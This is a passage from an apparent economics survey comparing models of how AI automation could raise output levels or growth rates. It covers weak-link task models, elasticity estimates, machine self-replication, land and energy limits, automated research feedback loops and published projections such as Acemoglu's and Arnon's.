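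An office that handles permit applications one at a time is an example with σ = 0.5. Each application goes through ten steps, and a different clerk spends a day on each, so the office finishes one application every ten days. If software does nine of the steps instantly, the last step still takes a day, so the office finishes one application a day, ten times as many as before. If the nine idle clerks then share the remaining work with the tenth, that step takes a tenth of a day, and the office finishes ten applications a day, a hundred times as many as at the start.

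Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same result for a whole economy. Let f be the fraction of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply. Before automation, every task receives the same input x, so output is A · x. AI then makes the input to all other tasks practically unlimited. Because ρ is negative, x_i^ρ falls to zero for those tasks, and they no longer hold back output. The original inputs move to the remaining tasks, each of which now receives x/f. Output becomes

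Y = A · (f · (x/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = A · x · f^(1/ρ − 1)

Since 1/ρ − 1 equals −1/(1 − σ), output has risen by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

With f = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 10 squared, or 100. This is a level effect, because once AI has taken over its share of the tasks, output again grows only as fast as A and the original inputs grow.

One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three reasons to be careful with such numbers is that AI can't supply unlimited input to a task. If AI could increase the input to each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even if AI did every task. They estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labor force.

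A more general formula shows how much this matters. If AI makes inputs m times as productive in the tasks it takes over, and inputs move to where they are most useful, output rises by a factor of

(f + (1 − f)/m^(1−σ))^(−1/(1−σ))

With f = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 6.8 if AI is ten times as productive as the old inputs, 28 if it is a hundred times as productive, and 84 if it is 10,000 times as productive. The full hundredfold gain therefore requires AI to be almost free compared with the people it replaces.

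Erdil and Besiroglu also admit that nobody knows f. They count a task as part of f if AI can do it at the same cost as a person, and they see no reason within this argument why f should be below 25 percent, which would give a 16-fold gain. They also caution that the rise in output might take so long that growth never becomes explosive. They consider this argument weaker than their arguments from full automation, but it has the advantage of allowing for the possibility that people keep essential jobs.

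### Infinite software and a 2 percent gain

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start from almost the same production function but reach much smaller numbers. They measure the tasks AI takes over by their share of costs, s, because national accounts report spending on software or labor, while nobody can observe what fraction of all tasks a machine does.

If markets are competitive, a group of tasks has the same share in total costs as in the sum of the terms that make up the average. The tasks that AI takes over therefore account for s of the sum, and the remaining tasks account for 1 − s. When AI becomes infinitely productive, its part of the sum falls to zero and the sum shrinks to 1 − s times its old value. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the gain in output:

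(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

For small s, this is roughly 1 + s · σ/(1−σ). Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If AI did everything software does now with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 0.9 percent with σ at 0.3, 2 percent with σ at 0.5 and 6 percent with σ at 0.75. In the permit office, if a step took 2 percent of the time, making it instantaneous would save only that 2 percent.

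The gain becomes infinite as σ approaches 1. Many people expect infinite productivity at any one thing to make an economy infinitely rich. Jones and Tonetti trace this intuition to production functions in which σ is at least 1.

Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, meaning everything a remote worker could do on a computer. About two thirds of GDP goes to labor, and they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, infinitely productive AI multiplies GDP by 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or about 1.19. They give the gain as 18 percent, while Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on a later article by Jones, gives it as 19 percent. The post describes the automated part as half of all economic inputs, but 19 percent is the gain from automating half of labor income. Automating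 half of all inputs would raise output by 35 percent.

The gain from cognitive work is much more sensitive to σ than the gain from software is. Output rises to 1.5 times its old level when σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times when σ is 0.75.

### The difference that moving workers makes

If all tasks are alike, the tasks that people keep make up the same share of costs as of the task list, so 1 − s equals f. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula then gives a gain of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), and Jones and Tonetti's gives (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)). Because the exponents differ, the first gain is 1/f times the second.

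The additional factor of 1/f comes from reassigning the displaced workers and equipment. Jones and Tonetti hold the inputs to the remaining tasks fixed, so their result describes the permit office while nine clerks sit idle. Erdil and Besiroglu move all the freed inputs into the remaining tasks. Each of those tasks then has 1/f times as much input as before, which raises output by the same factor.

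The table compares the gains with and without this movement, assuming infinitely productive AI.

| Share of costs AI takes over | σ = 0.3, inputs idle | σ = 0.3, inputs move | σ = 0.5, inputs idle | σ = 0.5, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

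Automating software raises output by about the same amount whether or not the freed programmers and computers move to other work, because they are a small part of the economy. Automating cognitive work raises output by about 20 percent if the freed inputs stay idle and about 80 percent if they move. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, automating 90 percent of the economy falls far short of a tenfold gain unless the freed inputs move. To raise output tenfold at that σ, AI would have to automate 99.5 percent of the economy if the inputs stayed idle, but only 80 percent if they moved.

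Moving inputs from automated tasks to the remaining ones also limits how much a low σ can hold back output. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that σ would have to be below about one third to prevent a massive rise in output, and they doubt that it is so low. Even with σ at zero, their formula gives a gain of 1/f, where f is the share of tasks that people keep, so output rises tenfold if people keep a tenth of them. If the inputs stay idle instead of moving, there is no gain at σ = 0.

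### When workers can move

The gain of 1.8 for cognitive work assumes that all inputs to the remaining tasks increase by half, including machines and buildings. Workers can move from cognitive to physical jobs, but this does not add machines or buildings. Suppose there are as many cognitive workers as physical workers, all the cognitive workers move to physical jobs, and the amount of capital stays the same. The physical workforce doubles, and with σ at 0.3, output rises by a factor of about 1.5. Over the following decades, companies would also build more capital. If capital grew in proportion to output, the gain would reach a factor of about 2.7, which would still be a level effect.

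The calculation with idle inputs is probably more accurate for the first few years. An accountant would need training to become an electrician, some occupations require licenses, and many older workers would retire rather than start again. Over several decades, large numbers of workers can shift between occupations much more easily because new workers can choose different ones from the start.

Jones and Tonetti's own account of American history depends on workers moving to the tasks that machines have not taken over. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. As the number of human tasks fell, each remaining task received more labor. With σ at 0.3, this concentration adds about 2.4 percentage points a year to what they call labor-augmenting productivity, which actually grew by 2.3 percent a year. On these figures, the concentration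 of labor accounts for all of that growth, and people became no better at individual tasks.

The estimate is rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines did in each decade, a step they call "heroic". If automation proceeded at half the measured speed, concentration would explain only about half of the growth in labor-augmenting productivity. Their results have also changed between versions. Balsinde (2026), summarizing Jones and Tonetti's February 2026 talk in *Past Automation and Future AI*, reports that automation accounts for around half of past growth. In their late March draft, American business productivity growth since 1950 would have been 87 percent lower if no more tasks had been automated.

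The same history suggests that the gains come slowly. A company normally hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The savings come later, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. AI could improve much faster, but the formulas above leave out this period by assuming that AI is infinitely productive from the start.

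### Tasks that machines never take over

Jones and Tonetti also examine what happens in the long run if machines can never do 5 percent of tasks. Their examples of work that seems likely to stay human for at least several decades include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom and negotiating a delicate business deal.

If machines became infinitely productive in 95 percent of tasks, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. That factor is 3.6 when σ is 0.3 and 20 when σ is 0.5. If the inputs displaced from those tasks also moved into the remaining 5 percent, the factors would be 72 and 400.

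For an economy like today's, where machines already do much of the work, a better estimate lies between 3.6 and 72. Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers move between tasks and starts from 2023, when machines did 81 percent of tasks and labor received 58 percent of income. In that model, raising the machines' share of tasks from 81 to 95 percent, with machines infinitely productive, multiplies output per person by about 8.5 when σ is 0.3. Much of the 72-fold gain has already happened, as people moved out of the tasks that machines took over in the past.

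After the rise, growth slows. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Productivity grows at the rate at which people improve, plus that gap multiplied by machines' share of costs. With machines at 42 percent of costs, as in 2023, the gap adds 1.5 points a year to growth. But as machines' output gets cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money on work that still needs humans. When machines account for only 5 percent of costs, the gap adds 0.2 points, and in the long run this contribution disappears.

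Economists call this the Baumol cost disease, after William Baumol, who studied why live entertainment and similar services take a growing share of spending. More generally, Trammell and Korinek explain that if essential inputs are hard to replace and grow at different rates, output growth approaches the growth rate of the slowest-growing input.

In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, so growth eventually falls to that rate, a quarter of the historical 2 percent. At 0.5 percent, output per person would take almost 140 years to double. They chose this figure partly by introspection. They suggest that a college graduate today is probably not much better than a 1950 graduate at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer. Their measure of productivity leaves out education, so better education could add some growth.

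In one possible case, AI causes a large jump in output, but growth then falls below its old rate. If output jumped by a factor of 3.6 and then grew at 0.5 percent a year, a baseline economy growing at 2 percent would overtake it after about 87 years. If the jump were 20-fold, overtaking it would take about 200 years.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, however, the baseline could not keep growing at 2 percent either. Most past growth came from automating more tasks, and an economy without AI would run into the same 5 percent of tasks, but later. If those tasks can never be automated, AI brings forward both the gains from automation and the slowdown that follows. How far output rises above the baseline then depends on the year of the comparison.

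### Robots that only people can build

The single plus sign for output in Trammell and Korinek's table comes from a model by the economists Mookherjee and Ray. The bottleneck in this model is different, because building robots still takes human labor.

In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version, the population is fixed and technology does not improve. Without robots, adding machines raises output until there are too few workers to use them, and output then levels off. Suppose instead that workers can also build robots. A worker with all the equipment she can use provides the services of ten robots, and each robot does one person's job in making goods. It is then best for everyone to build robots. The robots do the work of ten times the population, and output levels off at ten times its old ceiling.

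After that, growth returns to zero, because the number of robots depends on the number of people. Wages stop rising but remain high, and almost all income goes to human labor in the long run, since people are the only thing the economy cannot produce more of.

The ceiling disappears if robots become good enough at building robots. In the example, a robot that does a tenth of a person's work in the robot factory produces just enough to replace itself. A slightly better robot produces more than that, so the economy can grow by adding robots and machines without adding people. Mookherjee and Ray name this condition after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-replicating machines.

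In this example, a tenfold rise in output can remain a pure level effect only if robots are less than a tenth as useful as people in robot factories. For a hundredfold rise, they would have to be less than a hundredth as useful there, while still fully matching people at making everything else. Such a gap is possible if building robots depends on some rare human skill, but it seems unlikely to last long when there is so much to gain from automating the factories.

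### Evidence on the elasticity of substitution

No one has measured σ across all the tasks of an economy. Economists have instead estimated how easily capital can replace labor. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study by Knoblach and colleagues that found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues' review of many studies, which has a mean estimate of 0.3. They also cite recent estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young.

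Jones and Tonetti argue that all these figures are upper limits for σ. When wages rise, companies partly respond by giving machines tasks that people used to do. This makes capital and labor look more interchangeable, even if each task is as indispensable as before. They therefore choose 0.3, near the bottom of the estimates. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, a later version of their paper uses 0.2, which would reduce the gain from cognitive work with idle inputs to about 11 percent.

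These differences greatly affect the result. If people keep a tenth of the tasks and the freed inputs move to those tasks, output rises 18-fold with a σ of 0.2 and 66-fold with a σ of 0.45. At 0.87, the top of Knoblach and colleagues' range, the formula gives an almost 50 million-fold rise. No economy could achieve this with real machines, so at high values of σ the assumption of infinite productivity determines the result.

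Computers provide separate evidence that σ is below 1. Jones notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have responded to falling prices by spending a growing share of their money on it. The share of American business income that pays for information technology did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers were taking over new tasks, which should have raised it. This decline is hard to explain if σ is above 1, but it does not show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7.

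The answer may also depend on which tasks AI makes cheap. Trammell and Korinek contrast food with factory goods. When food was scarce, people spent more of their income on it because little else could take its place. Factory goods easily replaced handmade ones, so people spent more on them as they became plentiful. AI might replace a lawyer's advice almost perfectly but not replace a roof at all. A single σ for the whole economy averages over such cases. AI could also raise σ by giving companies new ways to work around shortages, and if σ rose above 1, the ceiling on output would disappear.

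### Whether any task stays human

Weak links can permanently limit AI to a level effect only if some essential task stays beyond machines, and many people who expect rapid progress in AI doubt that any will. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at every task that growth requires, including physical ones. He expects general-purpose robots around the end of the decade because AI can now learn across many tasks and the remaining problems in robotics are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. He argues that human labor will then no longer limit output, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human tasks and the rest will no longer matter.

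Jones and Tonetti run their model under three assumptions: people always do 3 percent of tasks, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, or all tasks are automated. Full automation leads to explosive growth in their model. They do not claim to know which version is correct, since all three fit the same historical data.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti treat innovation as a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks at once. In practice, companies can aim research at the tasks that hold them back, and their incentive to do so grows as fewer of those tasks remain. If 5 percent of tasks absorbed nearly all spending, an inventor who could automate even a few of them would have most of the economy as a market.

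Coey also questions the assumption in Jones and Tonetti's model that better computers don't make people better at the tasks they still do. AI that guides an electrician through an unfamiliar building might let her finish in half the time. This would be another one-time gain, but if such tools kept improving, long-run growth would settle above 0.5 percent even if people always had to do some tasks. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

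These objections are strongest for tasks that people do only because machines are not yet good enough, and weaker for work in which the human is part of what the customer wants. Jones and Tonetti include professional sport in their list, and Trammell and Korinek mention clergy and hospice nurses. Bayesian Investor accepts that some such work might remain human but says that growth does not depend on it. He may be right about industrial growth. But if rich people spend most of their income on human company and performance, this work will still make up most of measured output and slow its growth.

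Full automation would not remove every weak link either. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of the limits on growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist notes that AI cannot create more land. The formulas for the gain also apply to these limits if f stands for the part of production that depends on a scarce resource rather than on people. Under full automation, output could rise much further and level off later than in an economy that still needs workers.

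Even temporary weak links can produce a jump in output followed by slow growth. If AI took over 95 percent of tasks within ten years but needed another fifty to take over the rest, output could rise many times over and then grow slowly for decades before accelerating again. During those decades, nobody could tell from output alone whether the remaining tasks would ever be automated.

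## What would make AI raise the growth rate lastingly?

When AI takes over a limited set of tasks, output rises to a higher level but then grows no faster than before. Growth stays faster only if each year's gain helps produce the next. AI could make this happen in production, if machines could build more machines without more workers, or in research, if machines could find ideas that improve later machines.

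### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

Earlier inventions differed in how long they raised growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. Better lighting made work safer and more accurate, so productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing it. Once every workplace had light bulbs, output per hour stayed higher, but lighting no longer added to growth.

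The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, raised growth for longer than the light bulb did. Factories had used belts to drive their machinery from a central engine. Electric motors saved energy at first, and later let owners rearrange the factory floor. Baily and colleagues count the dynamo as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries adopt, that prompts further inventions and that keeps improving. Its long effect on growth is made up of many overlapping effects like the light bulb's, much as Guyana's growth came from one production vessel after another.

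The microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues expect such inventions to raise growth for longer because they lower the cost of later discoveries. They conclude from patents, company earnings calls and case studies that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. This evidence helps identify what kind of technology AI is, but it is little help in estimating how much growth will rise or for how long.

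### Machines that build machines

Saving more raises growth only for a time while machines still need workers. This changes if machines can do everything workers do. Trammell and Korinek write output in that case as

Y = A · K + B · L

where A is now what a unit of capital produces in a year by itself, and B is what a worker produces. Suppose people reinvest a share s of output and a share d of capital wears out each year. Once there is far more capital than labor, output grows at the rate

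g = s · A − d

This rate does not fall as capital accumulates, so reinvestment keeps the economy growing even without new technology. If technology also raises A, growth speeds up every year.

Growth on this route depends heavily on what the machines cost. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at 70 trillion dollars, or about $420,000 per worker. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, with a third of income going to capital, robot workers are worth building once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. A robot that could do everything a worker does would already be worth building at about $850,000. That maximum price rises with capital per worker, so full automation would eventually become profitable even if robots never got cheaper, as long as companies could build them at some price.

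At $850,000, however, robots could not drive growth on their own. A dollar of capital would earn about 14 cents a year. Reinvesting a fifth of that would add less than 3 percent to the capital stock each year, while perhaps 5 percent of the stock would wear out.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model with constant total factor productivity, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than s^(10/7) · $150,000, where s is the share of output reinvested. If a fifth of output is reinvested, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated in 2023 that enough computing hardware to match a human brain cost about that much. The estimate assumes that AI software can use hardware as efficiently as the brain does, and it leaves out the cost of a robot body.

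AI might also become able to make machines but not to replace people in making consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which σ between machines and workers in consumer industries is 1. Consumption then grows more slowly than capital, at capital's growth rate multiplied by its share in those industries. If capital grew by 30 percent a year and had a one-third share, consumption would grow by 10 percent a year. If σ were below 1, human labor would continue to limit consumption growth.

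### A fixed supply of land

Machines also need land, minerals and energy, and reinvestment cannot create more land. Trammell and Korinek include a fixed amount of land, W, which stands for natural resources in general:

Y = A · F^a · W^(1−a)

A is again TFP, F combines machines and workers, and a is the share of income that does not go to land. Once F consists almost entirely of machines, reinvestment makes it grow as fast as output. Output growth g then equals technology growth plus a times g, which gives

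g = (growth of A) / (1 − a)

In Lucas's model, today's economy follows the same formula, with labor in place of land. Capital receives 33 percent of income, so output per person grows 1.5 times as fast as technology. If machines do all the work and land receives 5 percent of income, capital receives the other 95 percent and output grows 20 times as fast as technology, which means automation multiplies growth by about 13.

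If technology grows by 1.3 percent a year, Lucas's figure for American TFP, automation raises growth from about 2 percent to 26 percent a year, or just under 30 percent with compounding within the year. This is a growth effect that requires technology to keep improving, but no faster than before. If technology stood still, the shortage of land would eventually stop growth, and automation would have only a level effect.

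The economy might take a long time to reach 26 percent growth. Each dollar of American capital now produces about 40 cents of output a year with workers' help. Suppose machines could produce as much per dollar without workers, people reinvested a fifth of output, and 5 percent of capital wore out each year. Growth would start at about 4 percent and take around 80 years to reach 13 percent. Growth would rise much sooner if AI also made capital far more productive per dollar, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation.

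### Research when ideas get harder to find

Now suppose that production still needs people and AI speeds up only research. In the semi-endogenous growth model, technology grows at the rate

g_A = c · R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, so in the long run A rises in proportion to R^(λ/β). The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about one third in the American economy.

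A one-time tenfold rise in research effort, on top of its usual growth, therefore raises technology and output per person by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, in the long run. Growth then returns to its old rate. A new microscope that makes every researcher ten times as productive has the same effect. When ideas get harder to find, an invention that improves research raises growth lastingly only if it keeps getting better.

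The gain could arrive quickly. Suppose output per person was growing at 2 percent a year, which in this model requires research effort to rise by 6 percent a year. If λ is 1, a tenfold increase in research effort immediately produces ten times the progress. Growth then jumps to about 17 percent in the first year and averages just under 8 percent over the first ten years, by which time output is 1.7 times the baseline. If λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work, growth in the first year is about 6 percent, and output takes almost 30 years to reach 1.7 times the baseline. Bloom and co-authors' estimate fits both cases because it gives only the ratio of λ to β.

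If machines do all the research, the effect goes beyond a one-time increase because the number of machine researchers can grow with the economy. Let n be the population growth rate. With λ/β at one third, technology grows at a third of the rate of research effort. Human research effort can grow only as fast as the population in the long run, so technology grows at n/3. Machine research effort grows as fast as total output, at the rate g_A + n, which gives

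g_A = (g_A + n) / 3, and therefore g_A = n / 2

If the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating research raises long-run growth in output per person from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. This increase is lasting but tiny, and both rates are far below the historical 2 percent, which depended on a growing share of people working in research. With a constant population, research could not sustain steady growth in this model, whether or not it was automated.

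Before settling at that rate, the economy would go through a burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of these chips has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, it would rise 64-fold in five years. If research effort rose as much, technology would eventually reach four times its baseline. The burst could also lead to machines that replace people in production, which might itself sustain faster growth.

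### When growth accelerates without limit

When machines do all the research, better technology raises output, which pays for more machine researchers, which improve technology further. If λ/β is below 1, each round of this loop adds less than the one before. If it is exactly 1, the loop sustains steady growth even without population growth. If it is above 1, each round adds more than the last, and the growth rate rises past 30 percent and any other threshold until something outside the model stops it.

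The economy-wide estimate of one third falls well short of this, but Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why the ratio could be higher for AI. The average ability of researchers probably fell as more people went into research, and companies could avoid this by running many copies of the best AI researcher. Correcting for ability, the economists Ekerdt and Wu estimate a ratio of about 3/5. At that ratio, automated research would raise long-run growth to 1.5 times population growth, which is still not explosive.

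Companies could also build larger AI systems instead of only more of them. Human researchers exchange ideas slowly through speech and writing, and no one can consider many ideas at once. A large, well-integrated system might combine ideas that no human team would, which could raise λ or lower β.

Progress in computing suggests even higher ratios. The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the chip research workforce, which gives a ratio of 5 if advances in other industries did not contribute. In AI software, the computing power needed for a given ability has roughly halved each year. The number of researchers has grown a little more slowly than this efficiency, so the ratio is above 1. But these figures describe only two industries, and most of the economy improves much more slowly. Research may also depend on information from factories, hospitals and other workplaces,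 in which case the rest of the economy would eventually limit the progress of even millions of brilliant virtual researchers.

The condition is much easier to meet if machines take over production as well. The table assumes that λ/β is one third and that land's share of income is 5 percent.

| What machines can do | Long-run growth in output per person | Condition for growth that keeps accelerating |
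|---|---|---|
| Research only | Half of population growth | λ/β above 1 |
| Production only | 20 times technology growth | Technology keeps improving and land does not hold growth back |
| Both | Keeps accelerating | λ/β above 0.05 |

Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion. Bloom and co-authors' estimate is high enough for growth to accelerate if a 1 percent increase in machines, including AI workers, raises output by more than about 0.68 percent. Explosive growth is therefore easiest to get from full automation of the economy, and much less certain if AI automates only research.

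### New estimates for AI research

Most recent estimates concern research on AI itself, where AI already does much of the work. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite this figure and estimates of the return to research effort, their equivalent of λ/β, in three areas of AI software. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the return stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

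The computing power needed for experiments may be an obstacle. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out an explosion through software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It's unclear whether they have to.

In Tadepalli's model (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026), AI raises the growth rate lastingly only if it becomes both more efficient, so that the same chips do more research, and more capable, so that it can perform a larger share of research tasks. Efficiency alone leaves human tasks as a bottleneck, while capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks. The returns to efficiency and to capability must each exceed 1. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes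 from the speed of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

The feedback from AI progress to AI research does not yet seem strong enough to sustain acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the effect at 9 percent since coding agents arrived, although it has been growing. They also explain how acceleration could end after a short spurt. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. This is a level effect inside the research process, and AI progress would speed up only until such gains ran out.

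Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* covers three feedback loops. It gives odds of about 50 percent that better software could sustain acceleration by itself, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for the production of more chips. These odds are judgments rather than statistical estimates.

Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily speed up economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at the work that makes up most of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the links between research in different industries, along with a loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.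 In their simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where the model's output becomes infinite. Weak links do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from the Jones of Jones and Tonetti, expects weak links to matter more in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He considers an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between research tasks, which is about the median across the fields he cites. At that elasticity, making all current research machines infinitely productive would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.25. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that human researchers do now, the factor would be 4, and if they took over 90 percent, it would be 225. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take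 over about half of those tasks, even if it is infinitely productive at every task it does.

Those factors apply at first, before ideas get harder to find. By Bloom and co-authors' estimate, even a one-time 225-fold speedup would eventually leave technology at only about six times its baseline level. Jones adds that slow progress in some industries would hold back the whole economy even if research sped up enormously in others. He differs from Davidson and colleagues mainly in what he assumes about the tasks that remain. Jones calculates the effect of automating a given share of research tasks, whereas Davidson and colleagues let automation keep advancing.

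### Models with a ceiling on growth

AI could also raise growth to a new, steady rate without making it accelerate if research has a speed limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to try one improvement before they know what to try next. A simulator that let them test many changes at once would raise the limit, but someone would have to develop it first.

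Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. If they improve as quickly as the number of virtual researchers grows, the limit never matters. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion takes longer to arrive. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may permanently raise the growth rate. Researchers have barely studied which case is realistic. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to increasingly large groups of AI agents and observing when additional agents stop helping.

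Shorter-lived profits could also limit growth. A company that invents a better product earns extra profit only until a competitor overtakes it. If AI made inventions arrive much faster, each would be profitable for a shorter time, and companies would have less reason to invest in research. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason. A government could counteract this by funding research or protecting inventors for longer, so this limit is less firm than the need to run experiments in sequence.

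Even a modest increase in the growth rate would matter if it lasted. Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year with 2.6 percent. Over 150 years, the slower rate multiplies living standards by about 15 and the faster one by nearly 50.

### Physical limits and the meaning of "lasting"

Less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources today, and Trammell and Korinek note that this share is not noticeably rising. It may rise over longer periods. If resources are hard to replace, output will eventually grow only as fast as people or machines learn to produce more from each unit. In that case, growth slows if λ/β is below 1, even if machines do all production and research. If only finitely many useful technologies exist, technological growth eventually falls to zero.

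Energy use illustrates how soon limits to growth could matter. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use. If output grew by 30 percent a year and energy use grew with it, the economy would need all of that energy after about 32 years. At 2 percent growth, this would take 430 years. Using energy ten times as efficiently would postpone the limit by 9 years at the faster rate and 116 years at the slower one. Energy from space could extend growth, but each tenfold increase in supply would also last only 9 years at 30 percent growth.

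If growth returned to 2 percent when the sunlight ran out, output would stay at about 2,600 times the baseline, so even explosive growth would end as a level effect. The increase from 0.33 to 0.5 percent growth in the semi-endogenous model could last far longer, but output per person would take almost 1,400 years to reach ten times its baseline.

If "lasting" means that faster growth continues for a chosen period, such as 30 years, nobody can confirm it until the period is over. The word could also describe the cause of growth, so that growth is lasting if it renews itself, as when machines build more machines, and temporary if it comes from a limited stock of gains, as when companies install AI in one department after another. The cause can be judged earlier, but this requires knowing whether machines still depend on human labor and how quickly ideas are getting harder to find.

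## What do published projections predict on each criterion?

Published projections of AI's effect on the economy range from a total gain of less than 1 percent over ten years to income that becomes infinite before 2060. Few extend far enough to show how growth changes later. Two demanding thresholds are useful for scoring these projections: growth of at least 30 percent in some year, and output at least ten times the baseline path.

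### Adding up gains task by task

The lowest well-known estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, explains Acemoglu's formula and applies it with different numbers:

rise in TFP = share of GDP in affected tasks · cost savings on those tasks

If AI cuts costs by 10 percent in tasks that make up 5 percent of GDP, TFP rises by 0.5 percent. Acemoglu estimated that AI could do tasks worth about 20 percent of GDP and that using it would be profitable for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of GDP. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) reports his estimate that TFP would rise by less than 0.66 percent over ten years, which implies savings of about 14 percent on the affected tasks. Companies would also invest more as they became more productive. If labor's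 share of income is three quarters, Lucas's formula implies that output would eventually rise by about 0.9 percent.

Arnon's projection, for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, starts from 40 percent of GDP instead of Acemoglu's 20. The difference comes mainly from how they read a five-step scale of what AI can do. Acemoglu took the middle step to mean that AI could do half of a task, and left those tasks out. Arnon includes them because the scale's creators defined that step as 50 to 90 percent of a task. He then assumes that AI saves 25 percent of labor costs at first and 40 percent in later decades, and that it spreads through workplaces about as fast as personal computers and cloud computing did.

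On these assumptions, AI added 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025 and will add 0.18 points in 2030. The boost peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, halves by the end of the 2030s and keeps shrinking as companies run out of new places to use AI. Output still keeps rising relative to the baseline and is 1.5 percent above it in 2035, almost 3 percent in 2055 and 3.7 percent in 2075.

A small growth effect of just under 0.04 percentage points a year also remains, because AI enlarges the share of the economy made up of industries that can use it heavily, and those industries were already improving faster than others. This shift accounts for nearly all of the additional gain between 2055 and 2075. Arnon's projection leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation, so it cannot show whether AI-driven research would raise growth for longer.

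The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned Acemoglu's choice of evidence. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel estimated AI would raise TFP growth by 0.7 percentage points a year over the next decade, compared with less than 0.1 points in Acemoglu's estimate. At that rate, TFP would be about 7 percent higher after ten years than it would be without AI.

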